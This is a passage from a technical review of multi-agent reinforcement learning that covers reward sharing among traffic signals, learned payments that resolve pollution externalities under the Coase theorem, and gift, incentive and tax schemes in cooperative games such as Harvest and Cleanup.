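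The loss of fast mixing is probably more serious. Blocked junctions can stay blocked long after the burst of traffic that filled them, so their state depends on the past for much longer. The factor μ then moves close to 1, leaving only the weak bound from time discounting. *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) also links the dependence between junctions to spillback. A neighbourhood large enough at noon may be too small at rush hour, when mistakes do the most harm.

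Time discounting is a questionable assumption for a city. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five seconds, a delay about six minutes from now counts half as much as one now, and a delay in an hour counts for almost nothing. If all delays counted equally, the simple proof that distant influence decays would no longer work. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that the influence still decays under a further condition on how the agents interact, and finds the decay in many randomly generated examples.

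Spillback also harms the junction that causes it. Once the next street is full, that junction can't clear its own queue, so even a selfish learner has some incentive to hold cars back. Counting the neighbours' queues may then make less difference, as in Zhao and Li's milder games. But the selfish junction is held up only after the street has filled, and by then other junctions may be stuck too.

### Learning the weights

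A fixed discount gives two neighbours at the same distance the same weight, even if one road carries ten times as much traffic as the other. Attention, a technique that calculates weights from current data, can weight them differently. *Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (2020) puts such weights into the reward and describes a risk in doing so, which is that a network that sets the weights in its own reward can raise that reward by giving the worst queues less weight.

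Suppose two neighbours have queues of 12 and 2, and their weights must add up to 1. With equal weights, the penalty is 7. If the network puts nine tenths of the weight on the short queue, the penalty falls to 3, although the queues are unchanged. The 2020 paper's remedy is to calculate the weights in the reward with a separate target copy of the attention layer, so that an update to the layer can't immediately reduce the penalty.

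*Communication Strategy on Macro-and-Micro Traffic State in Cooperative Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attention weights between junctions. It is safer to weight information than rewards, because a junction that ignores an important neighbour's data makes worse predictions and gains nothing by it.

*HONEST-CAV* learns from data how to divide the credit between junctions, without using the distances between them. All junctions share one reward, the average of their local rewards for letting cars through and keeping queues short. Each junction has its own value function, and training adjusts these functions until their sum predicts the shared reward. But a plain sum has trouble with effects that depend on combinations of actions, as Deshmukh and colleagues found with their odd and even choices. This is a problem for traffic lights because whether a green light does harm often depends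 on what the next light is doing.

Some papers still use simpler rules. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) keeps Chu's fixed discount. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) adds up the rewards of all nine junctions in a 3 × 3 grid with no discount, which is easier to justify in such a small network.

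### Measurements on real streets

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. Separate actor-critic learners at several junctions reduced delay along the road by 4.9 to 19.9%, depending on the time of day, compared with modern signals that respond to detected cars.

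*Traffic-R1* (2025) describes a language model, trained with reinforcement learning, that already controls real traffic signals. Its developers report that it serves more than 55,000 drivers a day and has cut average queues by over 5%. This is encouraging for learned signal control in general, but it doesn't test a spatial discount.

The largest reported gain comes from a single junction. According to the US Department of Transportation (2026), an AI-based controller installed in August 2025 reduced the time drivers spend there by about 30%. The controller simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of permitted plans. The evaluation measured only the time spent at that junction, so the 30% figure excludes any extra time drivers may have spent waiting at the next red light because they reached it sooner.

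## Two learners who bargain over pollution

City engineers can add the queues at neighbouring lights to a traffic light's reward because they decide what it learns from. Nobody has that power over two firms with different owners. But a firm harmed by another's pollution can change what the polluter's choices earn by paying it for the less harmful ones. Scheid and colleagues ask whether the harmed firm can find the right payment when neither firm knows its own profits at the start.

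They model the river as a repeated bandit game. In each of T rounds, an upstream and a downstream player each choose one of K actions, such as levels of output. The upstream player's average reward u(a) depends only on its own action a, while the downstream player's average reward d(a, b) depends on both a and its own action b. Each reward varies randomly around its average, and neither player knows the averages.

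### Low regret and a growing loss

Most good bandit algorithms are "no-regret", which means that the average regret per round, the shortfall from what the best choice would have earned, shrinks towards zero. Let a₀ be the action that earns the upstream player the most, and (a\*, b\*) the pair of actions with the highest total. The theorem assumes that a₀ is the only best action and that

u(a\*) + d(a\*, b\*) − [u(a₀) + d(a₀, b)] > 0 for every b

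This condition means that once the upstream player has chosen a₀, nothing the downstream player does can bring the total up to its maximum. In the paper, the condition lacks the square brackets and has a plus sign before d(a₀, b). That must be a mistake, because the proof subtracts the whole sum, and with a plus sign the condition would hold even for two firms that did not harm each other.

If the upstream player is no-regret and there are no payments, the total welfare loss after T rounds is at least

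Δ · (T − R/δ)

where R is the upstream player's regret, δ is the gap between its best and second-best action, and Δ is the smallest loss of welfare in a round where it plays a₀. On the river, firm 1 earns 50 from 10 units and 49.5 from 9, so δ is 0.5. Total welfare is 60 when firm 1 makes 10 units and 68 when it makes 6, so Δ is 8. Suppose firm 1 has lost 100 to experiments after 10,000 rounds. Each departure from 10 units cost it at least 0.5, so it departed at most 200 times. In the other 9,800 rounds the pair fell short by 8, which makes at least 78,400 in all.

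Firm 2 may have no regret either. Its regret compares its output only with its own alternatives, given what firm 1 did, and 10 units is its best output in every round. Both firms can therefore pass the usual test of good learning while their joint loss grows in proportion to time.

### Paying for a smaller output

Now let firm 2 name an action before each round and attach a payment to it. Firm 1 sees the offer and receives the money only if it takes that action. The smallest payment that works is the profit firm 1 would give up:

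τ(a) = u(a₀) − u(a)

For 6 units this is the 8 from the original river example. (At exactly 8 firm 1 is indifferent, so the offer has to be a shade higher.) Other levels of output need other payments:

| Units firm 1 makes | Smallest sufficient payment | Harm firm 2 avoids | Firm 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

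Firm 2 pays firm 1 exactly what firm 1 loses, so firm 1 always ends up with 50 and firm 2 keeps the rest of the total. Firm 2 therefore picks the output that is best for both, even though it cares only about its own profit, because maximising its share also maximises the total. Scheid and colleagues prove a matching result for learners, that the loss of welfare is at most the sum of the two players' regrets when both regrets take the payments into account. If both players learn well, the joint loss per round now goes to zero.

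The payment gives firm 1 indirect but incomplete feedback about the harm it causes. Firm 1 learns that making 10 units means forgoing a payment of 8. It doesn't learn that the extra pollution costs firm 2 twice as much, because firm 2 has no reason to offer more than it must.

### Finding the payment while firm 1 is still learning

Firm 2 does not know firm 1's profits, so it has to infer the 8 from firm 1's behaviour. Its policy, called BELGIC, begins with a binary search for each action. Suppose firm 2 knows that the payment for 6 units lies between 0 and 50. It offers 25, and firm 1 accepts. It then offers 12.5, which firm 1 also accepts, and 6.25, which firm 1 refuses. The payment must therefore lie between 6.25 and 12.5, and each further offer halves that range.

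Firm 2 learns little from a single answer, because firm 1 is still experimenting and may refuse a good offer by mistake. Firm 2 therefore repeats each offer for a whole batch of rounds and counts the refusals. Suppose firm 1's regret within a batch of 1,000 rounds is at most 100. If the offer is 1 too high, firm 1 loses at least 1 each time it refuses, so it refuses at most 100 times. If the offer is 1 too low, firm 1 loses at least 1 each time it accepts, so it accepts at most 100 times and refuses at least 900 times, which lets firm 2 tell the two cases apart. When the offer is less than 1 away from 8, the count may mislead firm 2, so the policy widens the range slightly after each batch.

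After the search, firm 2 adds a safety margin to each estimated payment so that firm 1 will almost always accept. Firm 2 then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm over all pairs of actions, one for each firm, using its own reward minus the payment as the reward for each pair.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about firm 1:

1. Its average rewards fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and firm 2 knows the scale.
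2. In any batch of t rounds with a fixed payment for each action, its regret is very likely to stay below C · t^κ, where κ is less than 1. Firm 2 needs upper limits for C and κ.

If firm 1 uses UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried arms, κ is one half. With batches of about T^(3/4) rounds, firm 2's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) · log T. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. Firm 2's guarantee weakens if firm 1 learns more slowly, because firm 2 cannot infer firm 1's preferences until firm 1 has learned them.

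The constants in the proof are large. With ten actions and 5 million rounds, the safety margin is about 3.7, although firm 1's average rewards differ by at most 1. Bringing the margin below 0.1 would take about 40 trillion rounds. The theorem shows that the loss per round eventually vanishes, but it gives little information about the loss over any period a firm could wait for.

Scheid and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten output levels and 5 million rounds, averaged over ten runs, and report that play converged to the social optimum once firm 2 could pay firm 1. They must have used different settings from those in the proof, which would take 6.3 million rounds for the search alone. In the simulation, firm 1's own best level was 5 and the best level for both firms was 8, so firm 2 was paying firm 1 to produce more. The mathematics is the same for helpful and harmful side effects, but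 the simulation did not test a case where a firm has to be paid to pollute less.

### Who owns the river

So far firm 1 has had the right to pollute. If firm 2 owns the right instead, firm 1 has to buy permission, so firm 1 runs the binary search. Without a deal, firm 2 would allow no pollution and earn 50. At 6 units it suffers harm of 24, so 24 is the smallest payment it will accept, and firm 1 keeps 42 − 24 = 18.

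| | Firm 1 ends with | Firm 2 ends with | Output of firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 owns the right | 50 | 18 | 6 |
| Firm 2 owns the right | 18 | 50 | 6 |

The owner gets what it could have had without a deal, and the other side gets the rest of the total. Changing the owner changes how much the paying side has to leave to the other, but this amount is the same for every level of output, so it does not affect which level the paying side prefers. Economists call this the invariance property of the Coase theorem, which is a later reading of Coase. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), his own text contains no exact formulation. Invariance covers only the output and the total. The split still depends on who owns the river, and the two firms in the example have 32 units of profit per round at stake.

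### Learners with long memories

The second assumption above is stricter than it looks. Suppose firm 1 keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and always chooses the action with the highest total. For 1,000 rounds firm 2 offers nothing, and making 10 units builds up a lead of 8,000 over making 6. Firm 2 then offers 12 per round for making 6 units, which is more than the 8 per round firm 1 would lose by switching. Each round now reduces the lead by only 4, so firm 1 keeps refusing for another 2,000 rounds. If firm 2 judged the offer on one batch of 1,000 rounds, it would conclude that 12 was too little. Yet after all 3,000 rounds firm 1 has no regret, because making 10 units every round would have earned the same 150,000 as making 6.

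Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, describe this difficulty and conclude that plain binary search does not work against no-regret learners in general. Scheid and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring the learner to have low regret within every batch. They prove that their version of UCB meets this requirement, but a learner like the one above does not.

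Zhang and colleagues replace the search with repeated adjustments. In every round the payer lowers the payment on the action the agent has just chosen and raises the others, keeping their total constant. The agent shifts towards whichever action now earns it most, and the payer then lowers the payment on that action. Over time, the average payments approach values that make all actions equally attractive to the agent. If the agent is firm 1 and can choose between 10 units and 6, the average payment for 6 units will end up 8 higher than the one for 10, which is the number firm 2 needs. The method reveals only the differences between the agent's profits, not the profits themselves, because an agent whose profits were all higher by the same amount would behave identically.

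This method works for every no-regret learner, whatever its memory. The payer needs about four times as many rounds to halve the error. The method is also expensive, with average payments as high as the top of the agent's utility scale, or about 50 a round in the river example. Firm 2 earns only 10 when firm 1 makes 10 units, so it would have to borrow heavily to find out that the right payment is 8. Zhang and colleagues show that the least possible total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a better schedule can't eliminate this cost.

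Once the payer knows the agents' utilities, it can use them to steer the agents. The second half of the paper gives a method for a payer that starts with no knowledge of the agents. With this method, the payer comes within about T^(−1/4) per round of the best it could achieve after payments, about the same rate as in the two-firm game.

### Pollution that builds up

Real pollutants accumulate, but each round of a bandit game starts afresh. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the bargain to an environment with states, where an action affects both the current rewards and what happens next. The smallest sufficient payment then depends on the state and must cover the agent's later losses as well as its immediate ones. If a cleaner route reduces the agent's reward by 2 immediately and by another 3 later because it arrives late, the payer must offer at least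 5.

The method has the same two phases. The payer first runs a batched binary search for every combination of state and action, then uses reinforcement learning on its own rewards minus the estimated payments. By Helou's theorem, the welfare loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes. One condition is that every state comes up often enough in each batch, which is hard to meet for rare states such as an extreme level of pollution.

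The theorem's assumption about the agent also needs repair. Helou measures the agent's regret against the best policy under its own rewards, without the payments. An agent that followed that policy and ignored every payment would have no regret by this definition, and the payer could never steer it. The proof also assumes that a limit on regret over all episodes holds within each batch, which is false for the learner with the long memory. An assumption like the one in the two-firm game, which includes the payments in the comparison and limits regret within each batch, would close both gaps. Without such an assumption, the result is a plausible extension of the earlier theorem, from a single-author preprint.

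The paper's simulation is simpler than its theory. An agent moves along a line towards a goal and has three actions. The fast one pollutes heavily, the slow one pollutes moderately, and a detour leaves the agent worse off but removes pollution that has built up. Pollution reduces the payer's reward at every step and again at the end, while the agent is rewarded only for arriving quickly. The agent learns through Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration.

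Without payments, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and pollution accumulated. With a subsidy for the detour, it took the detour more often, especially early in an episode. Average welfare rose and the final level of pollution fell, though Helou gives no figures for either. Helou had set the subsidy to match the agent's cost of cleaning up and kept it the same in every state. The simulation therefore shows that a learner responds to a well-chosen payment when pollution persists, but it doesn't test the two-phase method, which is meant to find that payment without knowing the agent's cost.

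### A seller that feigns reluctance

All of these results assume that the party receiving the money is trying to do well in the current round. If firm 1 understood the search, it could refuse every offer below 15. It would give up at most 7 in each round it refused and gain 7 in every round after the search. Because the search takes up a shrinking share of the time, this pretence would be profitable. Such a firm violates the second assumption, since refusing an offer of 12 throughout a batch costs it 4 every time.

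How much this pretence lowers welfare depends on how well firm 1 judges the amount to add to its prices. If it adds 7 to the price of every possible cut, firm 2 still buys the cut to 6 units, and only the division of the gain changes. If it adds 9, no cut is worth buying, and the total falls back to 60. Firm 1 doesn't know firm 2's losses, so it can easily ask for too much. Exaggerating some prices more than others also distorts output. If firm 1 asks 15 for a cut to 6 units but an honest 4.5 for a cut to 7, firm 2 buys the smaller cut, and the total is 67.5.

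Zhang and colleagues' guarantee leaves less room for this, because it covers any behaviour with low regret, including behaviour meant to mislead. An agent can hide differences in its utilities only up to roughly its average regret, which shrinks with time. But their model, too, excludes an agent that accepts large regret now to get a better price later. Helou cites *Learning to Lead* (2025), by Wu, Zhong and Yang, for a model in which the agent may deliberately mislead the payer.

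The problem has arisen in practice. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish farmers and waterworks by Abildtrup, Jensen and Dubgaard (2012). The farmers held the right to pollute and the waterworks could pay them to pollute less, but the two sides did not reach the outcome that the Coase theorem predicts. Abildtrup and colleagues attributed this to failures of the theorem's assumptions, above all strategic behaviour and unequal information. Learning can supply some of the missing information, but it does not remove the strategic behaviour.

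### More parties, and the cost of dealing with them

The two-firm game also leaves out the cost of bargaining. Firm 2 sees firm 1's output exactly, and payment is automatic. The deal is worth 8 a round, so it is worthwhile only if metering, contracts and enforcement together cost less than that.

Bargaining is harder with more parties. Suppose eight farms share the damage on the river equally, so that each loses 0.5 per unit. The cut from 10 units to 6 is still worth 16 to them together, but only 2 to each. None will pay 8 alone, and each does best if the other seven pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies this objection to firms that replace workers and so reduce spending on one another's products. Each firm harms all the others, and the paper argues that a bargain would need a coalition of all the firms, which could not hold together. It adds that Coase acknowledged that private bargaining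 breaks down in large groups.

The number of parties is less of a problem if each polluter harms only one of them. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) arranges the players in a tree where each player's action affects its own reward and its parent's, and only the parent can pay to influence that action. A town might pay the factory whose waste reaches it, and the factory might pay a mine further up. Each player starts its own search only after those below it have learned to respond well. The total loss of welfare again grows more slowly than the number of rounds if nobody manipulates anybody else. The eight farms do not fit into such a tree, because firm 1 would need eight parents.

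When all the agents affect one another, learning all their utilities soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues' method tells all but one agent what to do, pays them to comply, and studies the remaining one, repeating this for every combination of the others' actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of joint actions, which is already 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each.

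In the scheme proposed in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), players don't need to know one another's utilities. Each player promises to pay every other player for keeping to an agreed action, but never promises more than it could lose if that other player broke the agreement. In games where each player's reward is a sum of effects from its separate interactions with each other player, these promises can support the actions with the highest total welfare, in the sense that no player gains by changing only its promises or only its action.

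A player may still gain by changing both its action and its payments. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets nothing. A player that defects and pays the other 0.2 to keep cooperating is left with 0.8, more than the 0.6 it would get by cooperating, although the total falls from 1.2 to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore add a mediator that combines the payments and actions into one binding offer, which each player must accept or decline as a whole. With the mediator, the best joint outcome of any finite game can be an equilibrium, and the payments still sum to zero. Two firms on a river need only a court to enforce their contract, but a large group needs someone to draw up the whole package and hold every member to it.

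## Game-playing agents that learn to tax or pay each other

The downstream firm on the river could bargain because it knew who polluted its water and suffered the damage in the same round. Other harms appear late and fall on many agents. The victims can't easily tell who caused the harm, and no single victim loses enough to justify paying for restraint. Researchers study such harms in simple video games in which every agent learns for itself.

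### Apples that stop growing

Two games, Harvest and Cleanup, recur throughout this research. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses both, with five agents in each. Each agent moves around a grid, sees only the area near it, and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Suppose an agent finds the last apple in a patch. If it leaves the apple, 20 more will grow there about 300 steps later, and the five agents will share them equally. (These numbers are invented.) The agent can get a reward of 1 now by taking the apple, or 4 later by leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value, so the later reward is worth 0.2 now. The agent takes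 the apple, and the other four lose 16 apples between them. A more patient agent would leave the apple only if it expected the others to leave it too.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their water comes from an aquifer elsewhere on the map. The aquifer slowly fills with waste, and fewer apples grow as it does. Above a certain level of waste, none grow, and each episode starts just above that level. An agent has to clean the aquifer, which earns no reward, while the agents that stay in the field collect the apples.

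Hughes and colleagues checked that private and common interests conflicted in the games by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to free-ride. In Harvest, for instance, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of free-riders, but an individual could often do better by free-riding. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did poorly in both games.

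Hughes and colleagues' remedy is to make agents dislike inequality. Each agent learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its reward, N is the number of agents, and e is an agent's recent reward, a running sum in which older apples count less. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one agent has a recent reward of 10 and the other four have 2 each, guilt costs the first agent 0.4 and envy costs each of the others 10.

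Guilt improved cooperation in Cleanup if enough agents had it. In Harvest, envy worked better, even when only one agent in five had it. Agents in Harvest can fine each other, and the envious agent fined those that harvested too fast. Both signals arrive while an agent is collecting more than the others, long before the apples run out. But they respond to inequality rather than harm, so neither arises when five agents strip the orchard equally fast.

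### Gifts, and who bears their cost

Agents can also reward each other. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) put ten agents into Harvest and gave each an extra action that hands out a reward of 1, split equally among the other agents within range. The agents also had a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts:

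- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses the 1 that the others receive.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself, but can't keep any of it.
- Under the replenishable-budget rule, an agent gets 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents first learned to pick apples quickly and stripped the orchard. Their returns collapsed between about episode 1,500 and episode 3,500. Returns recovered only once the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game so often that those left could not exhaust the apples. When gifts took nothing from the giver's reward, the collapse was as deep and lasted as long. When gifts were zero-sum, so that the giver lost what the receiver gained, returns hardly fell, and the agents reached their final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the agents in the other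 two conditions.

Gifts given in return for restraint are at most part of the explanation. Agents act mostly at random early in training, so they often give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, each accident lowers their reward by 1 if anybody is within range. Lupu and Precup think that, to avoid this loss, the agents learned to shoot whoever stood in front of them, and were therefore already good shots when the apples began to run out. There is also some evidence of restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams, agents trained with zero-sum gifts harvested more sustainably than the others for part of the training, though they too became greedy in the end.

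A free gift does not change the giver's reward, so the giver gets no immediate signal about whether anybody received it. Free gifts also add reward that does not come from apples, and with a large budget the agents could pursue gifts instead of a good harvest. Under all three rules, the agents had almost stopped giving by the end of training. Each agent did best by accepting gifts and making none, and because the agents all looked alike, none could exclude those that gave nothing back.

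### Learning from how a payment changes its recipient

Giving a reward to another agent benefits the giver only if it changes what the recipient does later. Ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at discovering this benefit because it maximises reward within an episode, while a recipient may need many episodes to change its behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore has the giver take into account how the recipient learns. Its method, LIO, gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the others' actions and outputs a reward for each other agent.

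Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. An agent that goes to the door while nobody pulls the lever also loses 1. Neither agent gains anything by pulling, so selfish learners never earn a positive reward, although the best combined reward is 9. In a version with three agents, two have to pull, and the best combined reward is 8.

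Call the giver A and the recipient B. LIO trains A's incentive function in two steps. First the agents play an episode, and B updates the parameters θ of its policy:

θ̂ = θ + β · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ(η)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability B gave to the action it took at step t, β is B's learning rate, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Gₜ is B's total discounted reward from step t on. As in REINFORCE, the update makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Because Gₜ includes A's payments, B's new parameters θ̂ depend on the parameters η of A's incentive function.

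The agents then play a second episode with their updated policies. From this episode, A estimates how different payments in the first one would have changed its own reward from the game, J:

∇J(η) = (∂θ̂/∂η)ᵀ · ∇J(θ̂)

with ∂θ̂/∂η = β · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · (∇Gₜ(η))ᵀ

The factor ∂θ̂/∂η measures how A's payments moved B's policy, and ∇J(θ̂) measures how B's policy affects A's reward. With several recipients, A adds up the product of these two factors for each one. It then subtracts α times the gradient of L, the discounted sum of its payments in the first episode, and changes η in the resulting direction.

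Suppose B pulls the lever half the time, has a learning rate of 1, and gets a payment from A whenever it pulls. Raising the payment slightly from zero moves B's parameter by a quarter of the increase, which raises B's probability of pulling by about a quarter of the parameter's change. A successful pull is worth 11 to A, because A earns 10 instead of losing 1. A's reward from the game therefore rises by about 0.7 per unit of payment. Its expected cost rises by 0.5, because it pays in half of the episodes, so if α is 1, A raises its payment.

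With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated gain falls to 0.07, and A would pay nothing unless α were below about 0.14. The gradient covers only the effect of B's next update, although the same payment would keep changing B's behaviour over many updates. A small α corrects for this, but if α were zero, nothing in the objective would limit the payments. The cost is used only to train the incentive function and is not deducted from the reward that A's policy learns from, so the payments are not true transfers.

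In its basic form, LIO requires A to know B's policy parameters and how B updates them. In a decentralised version, A fits a model of B and simulates B's learning. A must then observe or estimate what B sees, does and earns, and know that B learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an agent without this information could not sensibly reward behaviour anyway.

"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" proves that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also reports that LIO agents consistently reached the best total reward in Escape Room, where ordinary learners with an action for giving rewards had difficulty, and found a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup.

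### A central planner that sets taxes

Hua and colleagues leave the payments to a central learner, the tax planner. Their method is called LOPT, for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. It starts from a definition of agent i's externality:

Eᵢ = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a\*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Q is the long-run total of all agents' rewards, a\* is the best joint action in state s, and a\*₋ᵢ is the others' part of it. The externality is therefore the total that the group loses because agent i does something other than its part of the best plan. The agent then learns from

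r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − Eᵢ

In the paper, this formula has a plus sign, which would reward agents for doing harm. The proof requires the correction to lower the reward for a harmful action, so the sign should be a minus.

Even with the minus sign, the formula is weaker than Pigou's tax. On the river, where each unit from firm 1 costs firm 2 an amount of 4, it gives:

| Units firm 1 makes | Firm 1's profit | Total welfare | Externality as defined | Firm 1's profit minus externality |
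|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 68 | 0 | 42 |
| 8 | 48 | 66 | 2 | 46 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 8 | 42 |

Firm 1 would choose 8 units instead of the best level, 6. Its own profit is part of total welfare, so the formula counts that profit twice and firm 2's loss only once, which gives the loss half the weight of the profit. A difference reward avoids this because it replaces the agent's own reward instead of being added to it. The definition also can't show that an agent helped the others, because no action can raise the total above its maximum.

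LOPT doesn't actually calculate this externality, however, since that would require knowing the best joint action. At every step, the planner instead chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent, which change its reward by

Fᵢ = −θᵢ · rᵢ + δᵢ · Σ θⱼ · rⱼ

The sum is the tax collected from all agents, and δᵢ is agent i's share of it. Suppose a harvester picks an apple and faces a tax rate of 0.4, while a cleaner has an allowance rate of 1. The harvester keeps 0.6 of the reward and the cleaner gets the other 0.4. The planner can also save revenue in a "bank" and pay it out later, which helps in Cleanup because the cleaning comes before the apples. A penalty in the planner's training keeps taxes and allowances roughly in balance over an episode.

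The planner is a reinforcement learner whose reward is the sum of all agents' rewards. It receives the full game state and every action and reward, but doesn't need the agents' parameters. Hua and colleagues argue that a planner that maximises this sum has in effect found the optimal tax. Their proof shows only that no agent would still prefer the harmful action under the best rates, and it leaves out how the agents influence one another. A tax well above the actual harm could also meet this condition, so the learned rates are not reliable measurements of harm.

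In Escape Room, LOPT quickly reached the best possible total reward with both two and three agents. Hua and colleagues give these totals as 8 for two agents and 9 for three, but by the rules of the game they must be 9 and 8. Learners without payments failed completely, and learners with a give-reward action did better, but their results varied a lot. LIO came close to the optimum but was unstable. Some of LOPT's speed may come from its learning rate, which was ten times LIO's.

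The Cleanup results are learning curves, with no table of scores. With two agents on a 7 × 7 map, LOPT came close to the best total, but so did most of the other methods, including ordinary learners that received no payments. This version therefore hardly tests the tax. On a 10 × 10 map, LOPT stayed near the optimum while agents with inequity aversion did much worse. LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour on either map when the agents could turn around, a move that Yang and colleagues' version of the game had not allowed.

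The hardest version had five agents on an 18 × 25 map where apples grew back slowly. LOPT outperformed ordinary learners and two methods that reward agents for influencing each other or for curiosity, but Hua and colleagues did not include LIO in this test. In one run shown in detail, one agent only cleaned, two only harvested, and two did both. The full-time harvesters paid high taxes, and the full-time cleaner received large allowances.

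### Preferences between whole episodes

The tax planner needs a number for every agent's reward, and it can only maximise their sum. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, start from judgments about which of two episodes went better for the group. Their method, MARP, trains one neural network that all agents share. The network takes in what an agent sees and does at one step and predicts a reward for it. If the predicted rewards in episodes x and y add up to Sₓ and Sᵧ, the probability that x is the better episode is

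P(x better than y) = e^Sₓ / (e^Sₓ + e^Sᵧ)

With sums of 12 and 10, for example, the network gives the first episode an 88% probability of being better. If the second was better, training raises the predictions for what agents did in that episode and lowers those for the first. The agents learn only from these predictions, no longer from the apples they eat. MARP therefore suits a designer who controls all the agents, but not independent owners.

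Caftory and colleagues tested MARP in Harvest with five agents. Agents trained on their own apples with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, always stripped the orchard and never recovered. Agents trained with MARP escaped this collapse. The network also predicted a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with apples on all four sides, although it had not been given the rules for how apples grow back. The agent in the earlier example lacked this information when it took the last apple in a patch.

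That result holds for the version of MARP that compares whole episodes. The other version compares the records of individual agents but labels each one according to how its whole group was judged, so a greedy agent in an otherwise restrained group is marked as good. The network in this version did not learn to distinguish isolated apples from others, yet the agents' behaviour improved about as much.

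The judgments can also take account of equality between the agents. Equality declined steadily in the version based on individual records when each episode was scored only on its total harvest, but it stayed high in both versions when the score was the harvest multiplied by a measure of equality. A formula made the judgments in every test, and people would be less consistent. Caftory and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, since they tried it in only one game and did not compare it with LIO or LOPT.

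### When the scale of rewards changes

Many payment schemes work only if the payments suit the size of the rewards. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, usually 1. A token of 1 is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma where both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the players face the same choice, but the token would have to be worth 10.

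Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid fixed amounts by having agents exchange differences between their rewards. Their method, DRIVE, adds three steps after each move:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training, and sends back the difference.
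3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

If one player in the dilemma defects repeatedly, it sends 0, and its victim, whose average has sunk to −3, sends back −3. The defector's reward becomes −3 and the victim's becomes 0:

| | Rewards in the game | Rewards after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
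| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 0, −3 | −3, 0 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. After a single defection in a long period of cooperation, the victim's average would still be about −1, and the defector would end up with −1, no more than it would have earned by cooperating. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the differences do too, and nobody has to adjust anything. But the change must be the same for everyone. If only one agent's sensor wears out and its measured rewards shrink, it will look exploited when it isn't.

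With two agents, one loses exactly what the other gains, but with three or more, the total lost can differ from the total gained. For example, if two agents earn 1 each and a third earns nothing, the first two each lose 1 and the third gains only 1.

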